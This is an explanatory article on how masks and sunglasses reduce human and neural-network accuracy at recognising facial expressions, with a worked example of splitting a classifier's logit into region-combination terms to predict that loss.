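# How masks and sunglasses affect facial expression recognition, and whether relevance patterns can predict the loss

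## What an expression classifier does, and what a mask or sunglasses hide

Facial expression recognition assigns an image of a face an expression label, such as happy, sad or angry, or a score for how pleasant and how aroused the face looks. According to *Facial Expression Analysis under Partial Occlusion*, a survey by Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2018), computer programs for this date back to the 1970s, and possible uses include driver monitoring, tutoring software and games. Most of the research used laboratory pictures of whole faces, but outside the laboratory people wear surgical masks and sunglasses, and put their hands over their mouths. The technical term for this is partial occlusion, and a "covering" is anything that hides part of the face. The earliest program for covered faces that Zhang and colleagues found dates from 2001.

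Covering part of a face usually makes an expression classifier less accurate, and anyone who plans to use one on masked faces would like to know in advance how much less. A 2024 proposal is to estimate the loss from uncovered faces by measuring how much the mouth, the eyes and the rest of the face each contribute to the classifier's output. Whether that can work depends partly on how classifiers compute their output and partly on where in a face the expression is.

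### From an image to a label

A classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns one number for each label it knows. There are usually seven labels: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. Some datasets add contempt. The number for a label is its logit, and the label with the highest logit is the program's answer. To turn logits into probabilities, the program applies a formula called softmax:

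pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the logit for label i, and the sum runs over all the labels. If there are three labels, with logits of 3 for happy, 2 for neutral and 0 for sad, the probabilities are about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. If a mask lowers only the happy logit, to 1, the answer changes from happy to neutral. If it lowers all three logits by 2, the probabilities do not change. Because a lower logit does not always cause a mistake, a forecast of logits is not by itself a forecast of accuracy.

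Programs that score pleasantness (valence) and arousal output a number for each, typically between −1 and 1, rather than a label.

Most expression classifiers are convolutional networks or vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds wherever its pattern appears. Early filters detect edges, later ones detect larger arrangements such as the corner of a lip, and the last layers combine everything into logits. A vision transformer cuts the image into a grid of square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A series of layers then mixes information between patches, in proportions that the network computes afresh for each image. A patch over the mouth can therefore affect a patch over the eyes from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional network needs several layers before one filter spans both. In both designs, the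 final score can depend on combinations of regions, such as a raised cheek together with a raised lip corner, which makes it hard to say how much the mouth contributed.

### The pictures the programs learn from

Four datasets recur in this research. CK+, which Lucey, Cohn and colleagues (2010) introduced in *The Extended Cohn-Kanade Dataset (CK+)*, is the oldest in style. It holds 593 posed sequences from 123 people, each running from a neutral face to a target expression, and none of the faces is covered. In the earlier version, the emotion labels recorded the expression the experimenters had requested. To fix this weakness, Lucey and colleagues revised and validated the labels.

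FER2013 came out of a machine learning contest. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes how its makers ran nearly 600 Google image searches using emotion words like "blissful" and "enraged", had people remove the wrong results, and shrank the rest to 48 by 48 pixels in greyscale. That left 35,887 images, of which 8,989 show happiness and 547 disgust. Later users have complained about wrong labels, for example in *ExpressNet-MoE* (2025). In a small test by Goodfellow, people agreed with the FER2013 labels about 65% of the time, compared with 68% for photographs of laboratory colleagues acting out the seven expressions, with a margin of 5 points on each figure. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that label errors do not make the task much harder for a human. This is only partly reassuring, because a network, unlike a human viewer, learns the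 wrong labels it is trained on.

AffectNet is much larger. Its creators ran 1,250 queries in six languages on three search engines and hired 12 annotators to label about 450,000 of the resulting faces by category and by valence and arousal. The budget allowed only one annotator per image, except for a sample of 36,000 that two people labelled independently. *AffectNet* (2017) reports that they agreed on 60.7% of this sample, with agreement near 80% for happy faces and near 51% for neutral ones.

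RAF-DB has fewer pictures but more labellers for each. *Expression Analysis Based on Face Regions in Read-world Conditions* (2019) reports that it contains 29,672 photographs from Flickr, each labelled by about 40 people. Most experiments use the 15,339 photographs that have a single basic label.

None of these labels is proof of what the person in the picture felt. A CK+ label describes a pose, and a label on a web photograph records how strangers interpreted it. The labels are also rough descriptions. Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) point out in *RAF-AU Database* that everyday expressions often blend several basic emotions, which a single label cannot express.

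The web datasets are also unbalanced, since people mostly publish pictures of themselves smiling. Of the 3,068 test images in RAF-DB's single-label set, 1,185 are happy and 74 are fearful, so a program that answered "happy" every time would score 39%. One of the networks in *AffectNet* scored 72% on the original test set and 54% after the researchers balanced the labels. Overall accuracy on such data therefore depends largely on recognizing smiles, which are mostly in the mouth, where a mask hides them.

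Very few faces in AffectNet are covered. The AffectNet paper reports that Microsoft's face software, run on 50,000 of the dataset's images, detected a covered mouth in 1.08% of them and covered eyes in 0.49%.

"Unseen faces" can therefore mean two things. The faces may belong to people absent from the training data. Lucey and colleagues tested this case on CK+ by training on everyone except one person, testing on that person, and repeating this for each person. Or the faces may be in a condition absent from the training data, such as masked. Good results on new people are weak evidence of how well a classifier handles masks, and a masked photograph of somebody in the training set is unseen only in the second sense.

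### Which movements each covering hides

Psychologists describe expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of numbered muscle movements called action units. Action unit 12, for instance, pulls the lip corners up. Libby and Scarince (2025), in *The effect of face masks on confusion of emotional expressions*, use the system to explain which expressions should remain recognizable behind a mask. The table lists the movements they rely on.

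| Expression | Around the brows and eyes | Around the nose and mouth |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | raised cheeks and lower lids (6) | lip corners pulled up (12) |
| Surprise | raised brows (1), raised upper lids (5) | open mouth (26, 27) |
| Fear | brows raised and drawn down (1, 4), raised upper lids (5) | open mouth (26, 27) |
| Sadness | inner brows raised, brows lowered (1, 4) | lip corners pulled down (15) |
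| Disgust | lowered brows, tightened lids (4, 7) | wrinkled nose, raised upper lip (9, 10) |
| Anger | lowered brows, raised and tightened lids (4, 5, 7) | none listed |

A mask hides everything in the right-hand column. Carbon (2020), in *Wearing Face Masks Strongly Confuses Counterparts in Reading Emotions*, estimates that a mask covers roughly 60 to 70% of the expressive area. Sunglasses hide less because they cover the eyelids but often leave the brows at least partly visible.

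The table also suggests which expressions are likely to be confused. When the nose and mouth are covered, disgust shows only the lowered brows and tight lids that it shares with anger. Fear and surprise share raised brows, raised lids and an open mouth, and differ mainly in whether the brows also draw down. *Effects of Interoceptive Awareness on Recognition of and Sensitivity to Emotions* attributes its viewers' errors with masked faces to these overlaps. The viewers often mistook fear for surprise and disgust for anger.

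### What people lose

Carbon ran one of the first experiments on pandemic masks. He took photographs of 12 people, each showing six expressions, added a cloth mask to a copy of every picture, and asked 41 viewers to name the expression. Viewers were right 89.5% of the time when the faces were unmasked. Masks lowered accuracy for angry, disgusted, happy and sad faces. The most striking error was reading disgust as anger, which happened in nearly 38% of masked cases and 2% of unmasked ones. Viewers also often mistook masked happy, sad and angry faces for neutral ones. The photographs came from a scientific collection of very clear expressions, so accuracy on unmasked faces is probably lower in ordinary life.

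Carbon did not test sunglasses, which makes it hard to separate the effect of hiding the mouth from the effect of hiding any large part of the face. Two other studies compared masks and sunglasses. In *Impact of face masks and sunglasses on emotion recognition in South Koreans*, Kim, Seong and colleagues (2022) showed 39 Korean viewers 252 pictures of Korean faces. In *The effect of face masks and sunglasses on identity and expression recognition*, Noyes, Davis and colleagues (2021) tested 300 people from Britain, a third of them "super-recognizers" who are exceptionally good at matching faces. The British figures below are averages over all 300.

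| Correct answers (%) | Korea: uncovered | Korea: sunglasses | Korea: mask | Britain: uncovered | Britain: sunglasses | Britain: mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 92 | 97 | 84 | 96 | 97 | 83 |
| Surprise | 93 | 90 | 61 | 89 | 90 | 71 |
| Disgust | 56 | 52 | 34 | 89 | 88 | 33 |
| Anger | 62 | 53 | 42 | 80 | 73 | 71 |
| Sadness | 64 | 48 | 32 | 52 | 41 | 49 |
| Fear | 15 | 10 | 14 | 68 | 54 | 38 |
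| Neutral | 91 | 95 | 90 | 89 | 92 | 85 |
| All | 68 | 64 | 51 | 80 | 76 | 62 |

In both studies, masks clearly reduced recognition of happiness, surprise and disgust, while sunglasses had little or no effect. Korean viewers were slightly better at recognizing happy faces in sunglasses than uncovered ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that the eyes had been a distraction. If so, covering part of the face can remove misleading evidence as well as useful evidence.

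The studies disagree about fear. In the Korean study, it was the only expression for which sunglasses reduced accuracy more than masks did, which fits the older view that people read fear from the eyes. But this evidence is weak, because the Korean viewers scored only 15% on fear with nothing covered, and guessing among seven answers gives about 14%. They called 65% of those uncovered faces surprised. The fall from 15% to 10% is statistically significant, but accuracy that starts near chance has little room to fall. The British viewers started at 68%, and masks lowered their accuracy about twice as much as sunglasses did.

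Viewers in Carbon's study recognised fear almost perfectly with or without a mask. But Carbon did not offer "surprise" as an answer, which removed the most likely mistake, as Cooper, Brar and colleagues (2022) point out in *The effects of face coverings, own-ethnicity biases, and attitudes on emotion recognition*. In their study of 131 people, masks lowered accuracy for every emotional expression, and the most common confusion was between fear and surprise.

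The results for sadness also conflict. The mask halved accuracy in Korea but made no significant difference in Britain, where the sunglasses lowered accuracy instead. Kim and colleagues consider a cultural explanation but note that the two experiments differed in procedure, so comparing them directly cannot show whether culture is the cause. The experiments also used different photographs. Age may matter too. *Impact of mask-wearing on emotion recognition accuracy and fixation duration* found that in young children, masks significantly lowered recognition of joy and anger but not of sadness or fear. The safest reading is that people recognize happiness, surprise and disgust mainly from the mouth, and that the relative importance of the eyes and mouth for fear, sadness and anger varies with the faces and the viewers.

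The contrast was sharper in a simpler task. In *Seeing emotions*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked students only whether a face was positive, negative or neutral. The 33 hearing students were right about 87% of the time on uncovered positive faces, 86% with sunglasses and 45% with a mask. On negative faces, which mixed sadness, anger, fear and a few other emotions, their accuracy fell from 88% to 67% with sunglasses and 66% with a mask. The 28 deaf students showed much the same pattern on positive faces, but on negative ones their accuracy fell more with sunglasses (from 73% to 52%) than with masks (to 58%). Masks reduced accuracy on positive faces far more than in the Korean or British studies, possibly because Chen and colleagues chose photographs with middling arousal ratings, and a mild smile may show less in the cheeks than a broad one.

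The size of the loss also depends on what answers the viewer may give. Libby and Scarince ran two experiments on photographs from CK+, which is also used to train classifiers. In the first, 100 people chose among ten answers, four of which (neutral, tiredness, annoyance and excitement) were never right. A mask cut their accuracy from 76.7% to 50.3%. In the second, 45 people chose among only the six real expressions, and accuracy fell from 83.3% to 70.1%, half as large a drop. Some of that difference may come from seven poorly recognised pictures that the researchers replaced between the experiments, and the figures for disgust rest on only three masked photographs. But the four extra answers clearly mattered, since they drew 93% of the wrong answers on masked happy faces in the first experiment. The list of labels can affect a classifier in the same way, because a lower "happy" logit causes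 an error only if another label's logit then exceeds it.

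## How much accuracy is lost when the mouth or the eyes are covered

Networks trained only on uncovered faces lost 31 to 74 percentage points of accuracy when researchers added an opaque mask to the test pictures, and 16 to 30 points when they covered the eyes. Networks trained on both covered and uncovered faces lost much less, usually 8 to 13 points for a mask and 3 to 6 for an eye covering.

The ranges are wide partly because a covering both hides part of the expression and adds an object that the training pictures did not contain. A forecast made from an uncovered face would have to account for both effects.

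### Drawing a covering on a photograph

The coverings in these experiments are nearly all drawings. Researchers start with photographs that already have labels and add the mask or glasses by computer. Shehu, Browne and Eisenbarth (2021), in *Emotion Categorization from Faces of People with Sunglasses and Facemasks*, describe the steps. One program finds the face, and another marks landmarks on it, such as points around the eyes and along the jaw. For sunglasses, the code works out the centre of each eye and the angle of the line between the two centres. It rotates a picture of sunglasses by that angle, so that the glasses tilt with the head, and shrinks them to 90% of their width. For a mask, the code finds the chin instead and scales the mask to the width of the image. The last step blends the covering into the photograph, pixel by pixel:

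new pixel = α × covering + (1 − α) × face

Here α is the opacity of the covering at that pixel. The covering obscures the face completely where α is 1 and only slightly where it is 0.2. An opaque mask, a mask with a clear window over the mouth and a clear visor differ mainly in where α is high.

Other teams covered the face differently. In *The limitations for expression recognition in computer vision introduced by facial masks*, Abate, Cimmino and colleagues (2022) drew masks with a similar program but covered the eyes with a plain black bar. In *Automatic facial emotion recognition at the COVID-19 pandemic time*, Castellano, De Carolis and Macchiarulo (2022) cropped each photograph to a strip around the eyes. In *Eye Importance in Facial Expression Recognition*, Rodrigues, Lopes and Lopes (2024) used MaskTheFace, a program that estimates the tilt of the head, picks a matching mask from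 a library and stretches it to fit six points on the face.

*Facial Expression Recognition under Partial Occlusion* (Rodrigues, 2024) gives the dimensions of simulated virtual-reality goggles. They are a grey rectangle centred between the eyes, 2.2 times as wide as the distance between the eyes and 1.5 times as high as the distance from the eyes down to the nose. If the eyes are 18 pixels apart and the nose is 12 pixels below them, the rectangle measures about 40 by 18 pixels in a picture 48 pixels wide. It extends 9 pixels above the eyes, which is usually enough to hide the brows. Sunglasses hide less, so "covering the eyes" can mean hiding quite different amounts of the face.

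When a covering is drawn onto a photograph, researchers can test the same image with and without it, so any change in the network's answer must come from the covering. The label also comes from people who saw the whole face. But the person in the picture was not wearing anything. A real mask presses on the cheeks, shifts when the jaw moves and casts shadows, and people who know that their mouths are hidden may change how they show emotion. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that a mask might affect the expression, but assume in their experiments that it does not. Researchers can test this assumption with human viewers. Grenville and Dwyer (2022), in *Face masks have emotion-dependent dissociable effects on accuracy and confidence*, showed 100 students both expressions that people had posed in a mask and expressions with a mask added to the picture afterwards. Testing a classifier on both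 kinds of picture would show how closely the accuracy losses from drawn masks match those from worn ones.

Drawn masks may also reveal part of the expression they cover. The program fits the mask to landmarks on the uncovered face, so a mask may be longer over an open mouth than over a closed one. A network trained on these pictures could learn to detect a dropped jaw from the mask's shape. Real masks stretch too, but they probably follow the jaw less closely.

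### One network under four coverings

Shehu and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests, on the posed sequences of CK+. They used the last half of each sequence to show the expression and the first two frames to show a neutral face, which gave 3,368 images. They set aside 350 for testing, 50 for each of seven labels, and trained VGG19, a convolutional network with 19 layers, on the remaining uncovered images. Because training involves chance, they repeated it 30 times and tested each network.

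| Covering on the test faces | Mean accuracy over 30 runs (%) | 95% margin (points) | Best network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.15 | ±0.23 | 98.57 |
| Clear visor | 89.95 | ±0.77 | 94.29 |
| Sunglasses | 66.69 | ±6.89 | 84.86 |
| Mask with a clear window | 35.37 | ±1.59 | 48.86 |
| Full mask | 22.75 | ±0.86 | 26.29 |

Guessing would give about 14%, so the networks did little better than chance on faces with the full mask. Shehu and colleagues' breakdown of the best network's results by expression shows what went wrong.

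| Correct answers (%) | None | Visor | Sunglasses | Windowed mask | Full mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 98 | 86 | 100 | 58 | 84 |
| Disgust | 100 | 98 | 80 | 0 | 18 |
| Fear | 98 | 98 | 86 | 46 | 22 |
| Happiness | 98 | 96 | 92 | 94 | 14 |
| Neutral | 96 | 94 | 84 | 46 | 22 |
| Sadness | 100 | 88 | 72 | 0 | 12 |
| Surprise | 100 | 100 | 80 | 98 | 12 |

The network scored well on angry faces in full masks, but it would have done so whether or not it could recognize anger, because it labelled nearly two thirds of all masked faces angry. It gave that label to 221 of the 350 pictures and was right 42 times, or 19%. It labelled 80% of disgusted faces, 74% of happy faces, 68% of neutral faces and 56% of sad faces angry. Shehu and colleagues suggest instead that the network did well on angry faces because the brows, eyes and forehead remain visible.

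The 97.15% accuracy for uncovered faces is probably inflated by data leakage. A sequence of 20 frames contributes ten pictures of the expression, each barely different from the next. Shehu and colleagues drew the test pictures at random from the whole collection, so the same person, and even the neighbouring frame, could be in the training set. The experiment therefore measures how coverings affect the recognition of largely familiar faces. On new people, the networks would probably have had lower accuracy even without coverings, leaving less room for it to fall.

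### Hidden information and a foreign object

The clear visor hides almost nothing, yet it lowered mean accuracy by 7.2 points. In the best network, the loss was mostly in anger and sadness, where accuracy fell by 12 points each. Since the movements of the face were still visible, the loss must come mainly from the visor's effect on the image. An opaque mask, with its sharp edges and large blank surface, alters the image much more, so 7 points is probably a low estimate of the accuracy lost from the presence of a mask alone.

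The windowed mask hides the nose, cheeks and chin but leaves the mouth, eyes, brows and forehead visible. With the mouth back in view, accuracy rose from 12% to 98% for surprise and from 14% to 94% for happiness, which fits the idea that the network recognizes both from the mouth. Accuracy for disgust fell to 0, which makes some sense because the mask still covers the wrinkled nose. The network also labelled none of the 350 pictures sad, including the sad faces. This is harder to explain, since the inner brows and lip corners were both visible. Perhaps the network had relied on the chin to recognize sadness, but it seems more likely that the mask itself pushed the logits towards other labels.

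The best network's most common wrong answer was anger with both sunglasses and a full mask, accounting for about half of the errors with sunglasses and 69% of those with the mask. Because the two coverings hide opposite halves of the face, they should cause different mistakes if missing information were the only problem. The network apparently tended to label unfamiliar pictures angry, whichever half was hidden.

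People and neural networks make different mistakes when part of a face is covered. *A comparison of humans and machine learning classifiers categorizing emotion from faces* (2022), by the same three researchers, compared how people and three kinds of network (VGG19, ResNet50 and InceptionV3) labelled the same pictures. With nothing covered, the networks were right 98.48% of the time and the people 82.72%, and the gap was mainly in anger, disgust and fear. When a covering made an expression unclear, people mostly answered "neutral", as Carbon's viewers often did, while the networks often gave some other emotion. In an article for The Conversation, the researchers report that the networks often labelled faces in a full mask as angry, and faces in a windowed mask as angry, happy, neutral or surprised.

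Which wrong emotion the program picks matters in practice, because a robot that mistakes a frightened person's expression for neutral will probably do nothing, while one that mistakes it for happy may do something harmful. *A comparison of humans and machine learning classifiers* also found that the pattern of errors changes with the balance of labels in the training data, so the bias toward anger is unlikely to be a general property of networks.

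### Separating the two losses by training

Another way to separate the losses is to train a network on covered faces so that the covering is familiar. Any remaining loss should then be due mostly to hidden information. Abate and colleagues tested three published networks on faces with drawn masks and on faces with black bars over the eyes, first after training on uncovered faces and then after training on faces with the same covering.

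| Accuracy (%) | Uncovered | Mask, ordinary training | Mask, trained on masks | Eye bar, ordinary training | Eye bar, trained on bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual Masking Network (FER2013) | 74.1 | 33.0 | 62.0 | 54.5 | 68.5 |
| FER-CNNs (FER2013) | 62.9 | 32.1 | 54.2 | 45.6 | 56.8 |
| Amending Representation Module (RAF-DB) | 90.4 | 45.5 | 82.3 | 74.3 | 84.3 |

In the first row, a mask lowered the Residual Masking Network's accuracy by 41.2 points after ordinary training and by 12.1 points after training on masks. By this estimate, about 12 points of the loss come from hidden information and the other 29 from the network not having been trained on masks. For the RAF-DB network, the split is about 8 and 37 points. With the eye bar, hidden information accounts for about 6 points for each of the three networks.

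These splits are rough. If the shape of a drawn mask gave a network information about the jaw, the true loss from hiding the mouth is larger than 8 to 12 points. The larger share of the loss, which training removed, is not all due to the foreign object. A network trained on whole faces may hardly use the cheeks and eyelids to recognize a smile, because the mouth is usually enough. It then fails when a mask hides the mouth, even though useful evidence is still visible. Training on masked faces teaches it to use that evidence as well as to tolerate the mask.

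Castellano and colleagues cropped faces instead of covering them. They took the roughly 33,100 FER2013 pictures in which a program could find the facial landmarks, and trained one ResNet50 network on whole faces and another on strips around the eyes. Accuracy was 73.21% on whole faces and 63.52% on strips. With an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to some parts of the image, accuracy was 74.32% on whole faces and 62.62% on strips. The loss of 10 to 12 points is close to the 12 that Abate and colleagues found on the same dataset with a different network and drawn masks. The strips also cut off the forehead, which a mask leaves visible, so they may slightly overstate how much a mask hides.

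| Correct answers (%) | Whole face | Strip around the eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 92 | 82 |
| Surprise | 84 | 75 |
| Neutral | 74 | 61 |
| Anger | 67 | 56 |
| Disgust | 67 | 52 |
| Sadness | 59 | 51 |
| Fear | 54 | 48 |

Accuracy does not fall drastically for any expression here. A network trained on eye strips recognized 82% of happy faces without seeing the mouth, whereas the best network in the CK+ experiment recognized 14% of happy faces in a full mask and labelled most of the rest as angry. The datasets differ, but the gap is too large for the information hidden by the mask to be the main cause of the CK+ result.

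Castellano and colleagues also asked 81 people to label 301 of the eye strips and kept the 277 on which at least three of five people agreed. The people matched the dataset's labels 49% of the time, and the network 63%. This comparison slightly favors the network, because its 63% comes from the full test set, where easy happy faces are common, while the people saw equal numbers of each expression. Averaged equally over the seven expressions, the network's score is about 61%. The network also had the advantage of learning from FER2013's labels, including the errors. Even so, the strips clearly contain more information than these people used, especially about fear, which they recognized 17% of the time and the network 48%.

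### Goggles and masks on FERPlus

FERPlus uses the FER2013 pictures, each relabeled by ten people, and adds contempt as an eighth expression. Rodrigues and colleagues used it to compare the effects of goggles and surgical masks on three networks and on an ensemble in which the three vote. They altered the pictures before training, so the networks apparently trained on covered faces, and the results should be compared with the "trained on masks" figures above.

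VGG19 scored 83.0% on uncovered faces, 79.5% with goggles and 70.4% with masks. EfficientNet-B1 scored 82.3%, 79.7% and about 71%. The ensemble fell from 85.3% to 82.8% with goggles and 68.8% with masks. The third network, ResNet18, reportedly fell from 86.1% to 77.3% with goggles and 69.5% with masks, but the 86.1% is doubtful. In the class-by-class results in Rodrigues's thesis, ResNet18 does no better than VGG19 on any common expression, which does not fit an overall score three points higher. The 86.1% is also exactly ResNet18's score on neutral faces, so it may be a copying error.

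Goggles lowered the accuracy of VGG19 and EfficientNet-B1 by about 3 percentage points and masks lowered it by 11 to 13, even though the goggles probably hide the brows as well as the eyes. Rodrigues and colleagues conclude that the eyes are pivotal, which is hard to reconcile with these results. In VGG19, goggles barely changed the recognition of happiness (92% to 91%), while masks lowered it to 80%. Recognition of anger fell from 77% to 67% with goggles and to 57% with masks. Masks lowered recognition of surprise from 87% to 81%, a smaller drop than in human viewers. The raised brows may be enough for a trained network to recognize surprise, or the drawn masks may have shown that the mouth was open.

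The figures for rare expressions mean very little. VGG19 recognized 43% of disgusted faces uncovered and 52% in goggles, but the thesis's percentages for disgust all fit a test set of 21 disgusted faces, which would make the difference two pictures. The thesis also drops pictures on which the program could not place the goggles, including some of poor quality, so the covered test may be slightly easier than the uncovered one.

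Rodrigues repeated the experiment on FERV39K, a collection of 38,935 video clips, but the results are poor evidence about either masks or goggles. VGG19's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 80.8% with either covering. Nearly all of the loss was in neutral faces, which fell from 94% to 32% with goggles and 30% with masks, while happy faces rose from 92% to about 97%. Two coverings that hide different regions are unlikely to harm the same label so badly and both improve another. When Rodrigues merged the labels into positive, negative and neutral, VGG19 recognized only 31% of neutral faces even with nothing covered. This suggests a problem with the neutral label or the training, and the coverings may have little to do with it. Rodrigues also pooled the 1.13 million frames before splitting them into training and test sets, so a typical test frame had more than 20 frames from the same clip in the training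 set.

### Why the losses differ so much

Much of the variation between datasets comes from counting the loss in percentage points. A program that gives the same answer for every picture scores 14% on the balanced CK+ test, about 25% on FER2013 and 39% on RAF-DB, where happy faces are common. On masked faces, networks with ordinary training scored 23%, 32 to 33% and 45% respectively, less than 10 points above this baseline. The loss in points therefore depends mostly on how far above the baseline the network scored on uncovered faces.

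| Share of above-floor accuracy lost (%) | Full mask | Eyes covered |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 on CK+ | 90 | 37 |
| Residual Masking Network on FER2013 | 84 | 40 |
| FER-CNNs on FER2013 | 81 | 46 |
| Amending Representation Module on RAF-DB | 87 | 31 |

Losses that range from 31 to 74 points are fairly similar when counted this way. A drawn mask removes 80 to 90% of an unprepared network's accuracy above the constant-answer baseline, and an eye covering removes 30 to 45%. An experiment by Greco and colleagues, which Castellano and colleagues cite, fits this pattern. Their network's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 46.5% when they added masks to RAF-DB, a loss of about 83% of its accuracy above the baseline.

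The mouth and eye results in the table are less comparable than they look. A mask covers nearly half of the face, much more than a bar or a pair of glasses, so some of the difference comes from the area covered. The objects also look different. Covering an equally large but unimportant part of the face with the same material would show how much of the loss is specific to the mouth, but none of these experiments did this.

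All of these results come from convolutional networks tested between 2021 and 2024, and they may be a poor guide to newer systems. General vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have trained on far more varied images, presumably including many people in masks and sunglasses, so covered faces should differ less from their training data. *Anatomy of a Feeling* (2025) tests whether such models can recognize emotion from the body, with every face completely painted over. The researchers decided against hiding only the eyes or mouth because their photographs include many side views and distant figures, on which partial covering is often unreliable. Their experiment therefore cannot show how much accuracy these models would lose with a mask or sunglasses.

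Networks of the same design can lose very different amounts of accuracy when the eyes are covered. In the CK+ experiment, the mean accuracy on faces in sunglasses has a margin of error of 6.89 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points across the 30 runs. The best network scored 85% on these faces, and others must have scored below 50%. All 30 had the same architecture and the same pool of training pictures, and their accuracy on uncovered faces had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points. Accuracy on uncovered faces is therefore almost useless for predicting which of these networks will stay accurate on faces in sunglasses, and an average from published experiments can't be used to predict this either. A useful forecast has to use information about how the particular network works internally, such as how much its output depends on the eyes.

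## How relevance is divided among the eyes, the mouth and the rest of the face

A heatmap is a common way to see what a particular network relies on. It gives each pixel or patch a score for how much it raised or lowered a logit. Suppose a smiling face has a happy logit of 5 and the scores around the mouth add up to 3. A mask would not necessarily lower the logit to 2, because we can't tell from the mouth's total whether the mouth matters by itself or only together with the eyes.

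Three hypothetical networks illustrate why the difference matters. Each uses only the eyes and mouth and gives the same smiling face a happy logit of 4.

| Happy logit | Only eyes visible | Only mouth visible | Both visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that adds the two | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Network that needs both | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Network that needs either one | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The eyes and mouth have equal roles in each network, so a heatmap that divides relevance equally always assigns 2 to each. But hiding the mouth leaves a logit of 2 in the network that adds their contributions, 0 in the network that requires both, and 4 in the network that requires either one.

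*Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024; XAI stands for "explainable artificial intelligence") proposes a way to distinguish such networks. The method attributes part of a network's output to each combination of regions, then adds up the parts that fit a logical statement such as "not mouth". One figure shows a heatmap of a face beside the relevance of several such statements.

### Splitting a logit into terms

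The calculation treats a logit as a sum with one term for every possible set of regions:

f(all regions) = Σ μ(L), summed over every set of regions L

The term μ(L), which the paper calls a multi-order term, is the part of the logit that comes from exactly the regions in L acting together. The three regions (the eyes, the mouth and the rest of the face) form seven non-empty sets, so there are seven such terms. An eighth term, for the empty set, is zero because the paper assumes that the output is zero when nothing is visible.

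One way to find the terms is a formula from game theory. The economist John Harsanyi used it to work out what a group of players gains by cooperating, beyond what its smaller groups could already achieve. The gain is called the Harsanyi dividend:

μ(L) = Σ (−1)^(|L| − |K|) f(K), summed over every set K contained in L

Here f(K) is the logit when only the regions in K are visible, and |K| is the number of regions in K. The sign alternates so that nothing counts twice. For a single region, the term is the logit with that region alone. For a pair, it is the logit with both regions visible minus the two logits with each region alone.

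The table below works through an invented smiling face. Its last three columns belong to the next step.

| Visible regions | Happy logit | Term μ | "not mouth" | "not eyes" | "mouth and not eyes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mouth | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Eyes and mouth | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eyes and rest | 1.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
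| Mouth and rest | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 5.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relevance of the query | | | 1.8 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The terms for the pairs are:

- eyes and mouth: 2.7 − 0.5 − 2.0 = 0.2
- eyes and rest: 1.8 − 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.3
- mouth and rest: 4.0 − 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0

For all three regions, the formula subtracts the pairs and adds the single regions back:

5.2 − (2.7 + 1.8 + 4.0) + (0.5 + 2.0 + 1.0) = 0.2

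The seven terms add up to 5.2, the logit for the whole face. The largest joint term is 1.0, for the mouth and the rest of the face. On a real face, a term like this might arise because raised cheeks make a lifted lip corner more convincing.

Terms can also be negative. In the network that needs either the eyes or the mouth, each region has a term of 4 and the pair has a term of −4, because the second region adds nothing once the first is visible. The terms for the eyes, the mouth and the pair are 0, 0 and 4 in the network that needs both regions, and 2, 2 and 0 in the network that adds their contributions. The terms differ across the three networks even though the heatmap was the same for all of them.

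### Adding up the terms that fit a query

A statement about which regions are present or absent is a query. Each query has a filter vector, a list with a 1 for every set of regions that fits the statement and a 0 for every set that does not. The last three columns of the table are filter vectors. The relevance of a query q is

A(q) = Σ w(L) × filter(L) × μ(L)

where w(L) is a weight for each term. With all the weights set to 1, this simply adds up the terms that pass the filter. In logical notation, ¬ means "not":

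- A(¬mouth) = 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.3 = 1.8
- A(¬eyes) = 2.0 + 1.0 + 1.0 = 4.0
- A(mouth and ¬eyes) = 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0

A(¬mouth), the absence relevance of the mouth, is the output left after dropping every term that involves the mouth. The preview uses this number, calculated on an uncovered face, to estimate the logit for the same face with the mouth hidden. By this estimate, hiding the mouth would lower the happy logit from 5.2 to 1.8, while hiding the eyes would lower it only to 4.0.

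The query "mouth and not eyes" measures how much the mouth contributes without the eyes. Its value is 3.0, out of a total of 3.4 for all terms that involve the mouth, and this part would remain if the eyes were covered. A network with a low value for this query but a high total for the mouth would need to see the eyes to make much use of a smile.

The preview differs from a heatmap in its weights. If the weight is 1 divided by the number of regions in the set, the relevance of "mouth" is its Shapley value, which splits each joint term evenly among the regions involved. Many heatmap methods are meant to approximate Shapley values. In the example, these are 2.67 for the mouth, 0.82 for the eyes and 1.72 for the rest. Subtracting the mouth's share from 5.2 leaves 2.53, which is 0.73 too high because it still includes the eyes' and the rest's shares of the joint terms that involve the mouth.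 Those shares also disappear when the mouth is hidden.

A real network rarely outputs zero when nothing is visible, and usually gives some labels a higher logit than others even for a blank image. Assuming an output of zero still does not change A(¬mouth). If the happy logit for a blank image were 0.4, the assumption would make each single-region term 0.4 too high and each pair's term 0.4 too low. Two single-region terms and one pair term leave out the mouth, so their errors add up to 0.4, which makes up for the missing empty-set term. The individual terms are still wrong, so a small term for the eyes might reflect only the network's general tendency to predict "happy".

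### When a lower logit changes the label

Suppose the same network gives this face a neutral logit of 1.5 when it is uncovered and 2.1 without the mouth. The program classifies the uncovered face as happy, by 5.2 to 1.5, and the face without the mouth as neutral, by 2.1 to 1.8. If the neutral logit had stayed at 1.5, the program would still have classified the face without the mouth as happy, even though the happy logit fell by almost two thirds.

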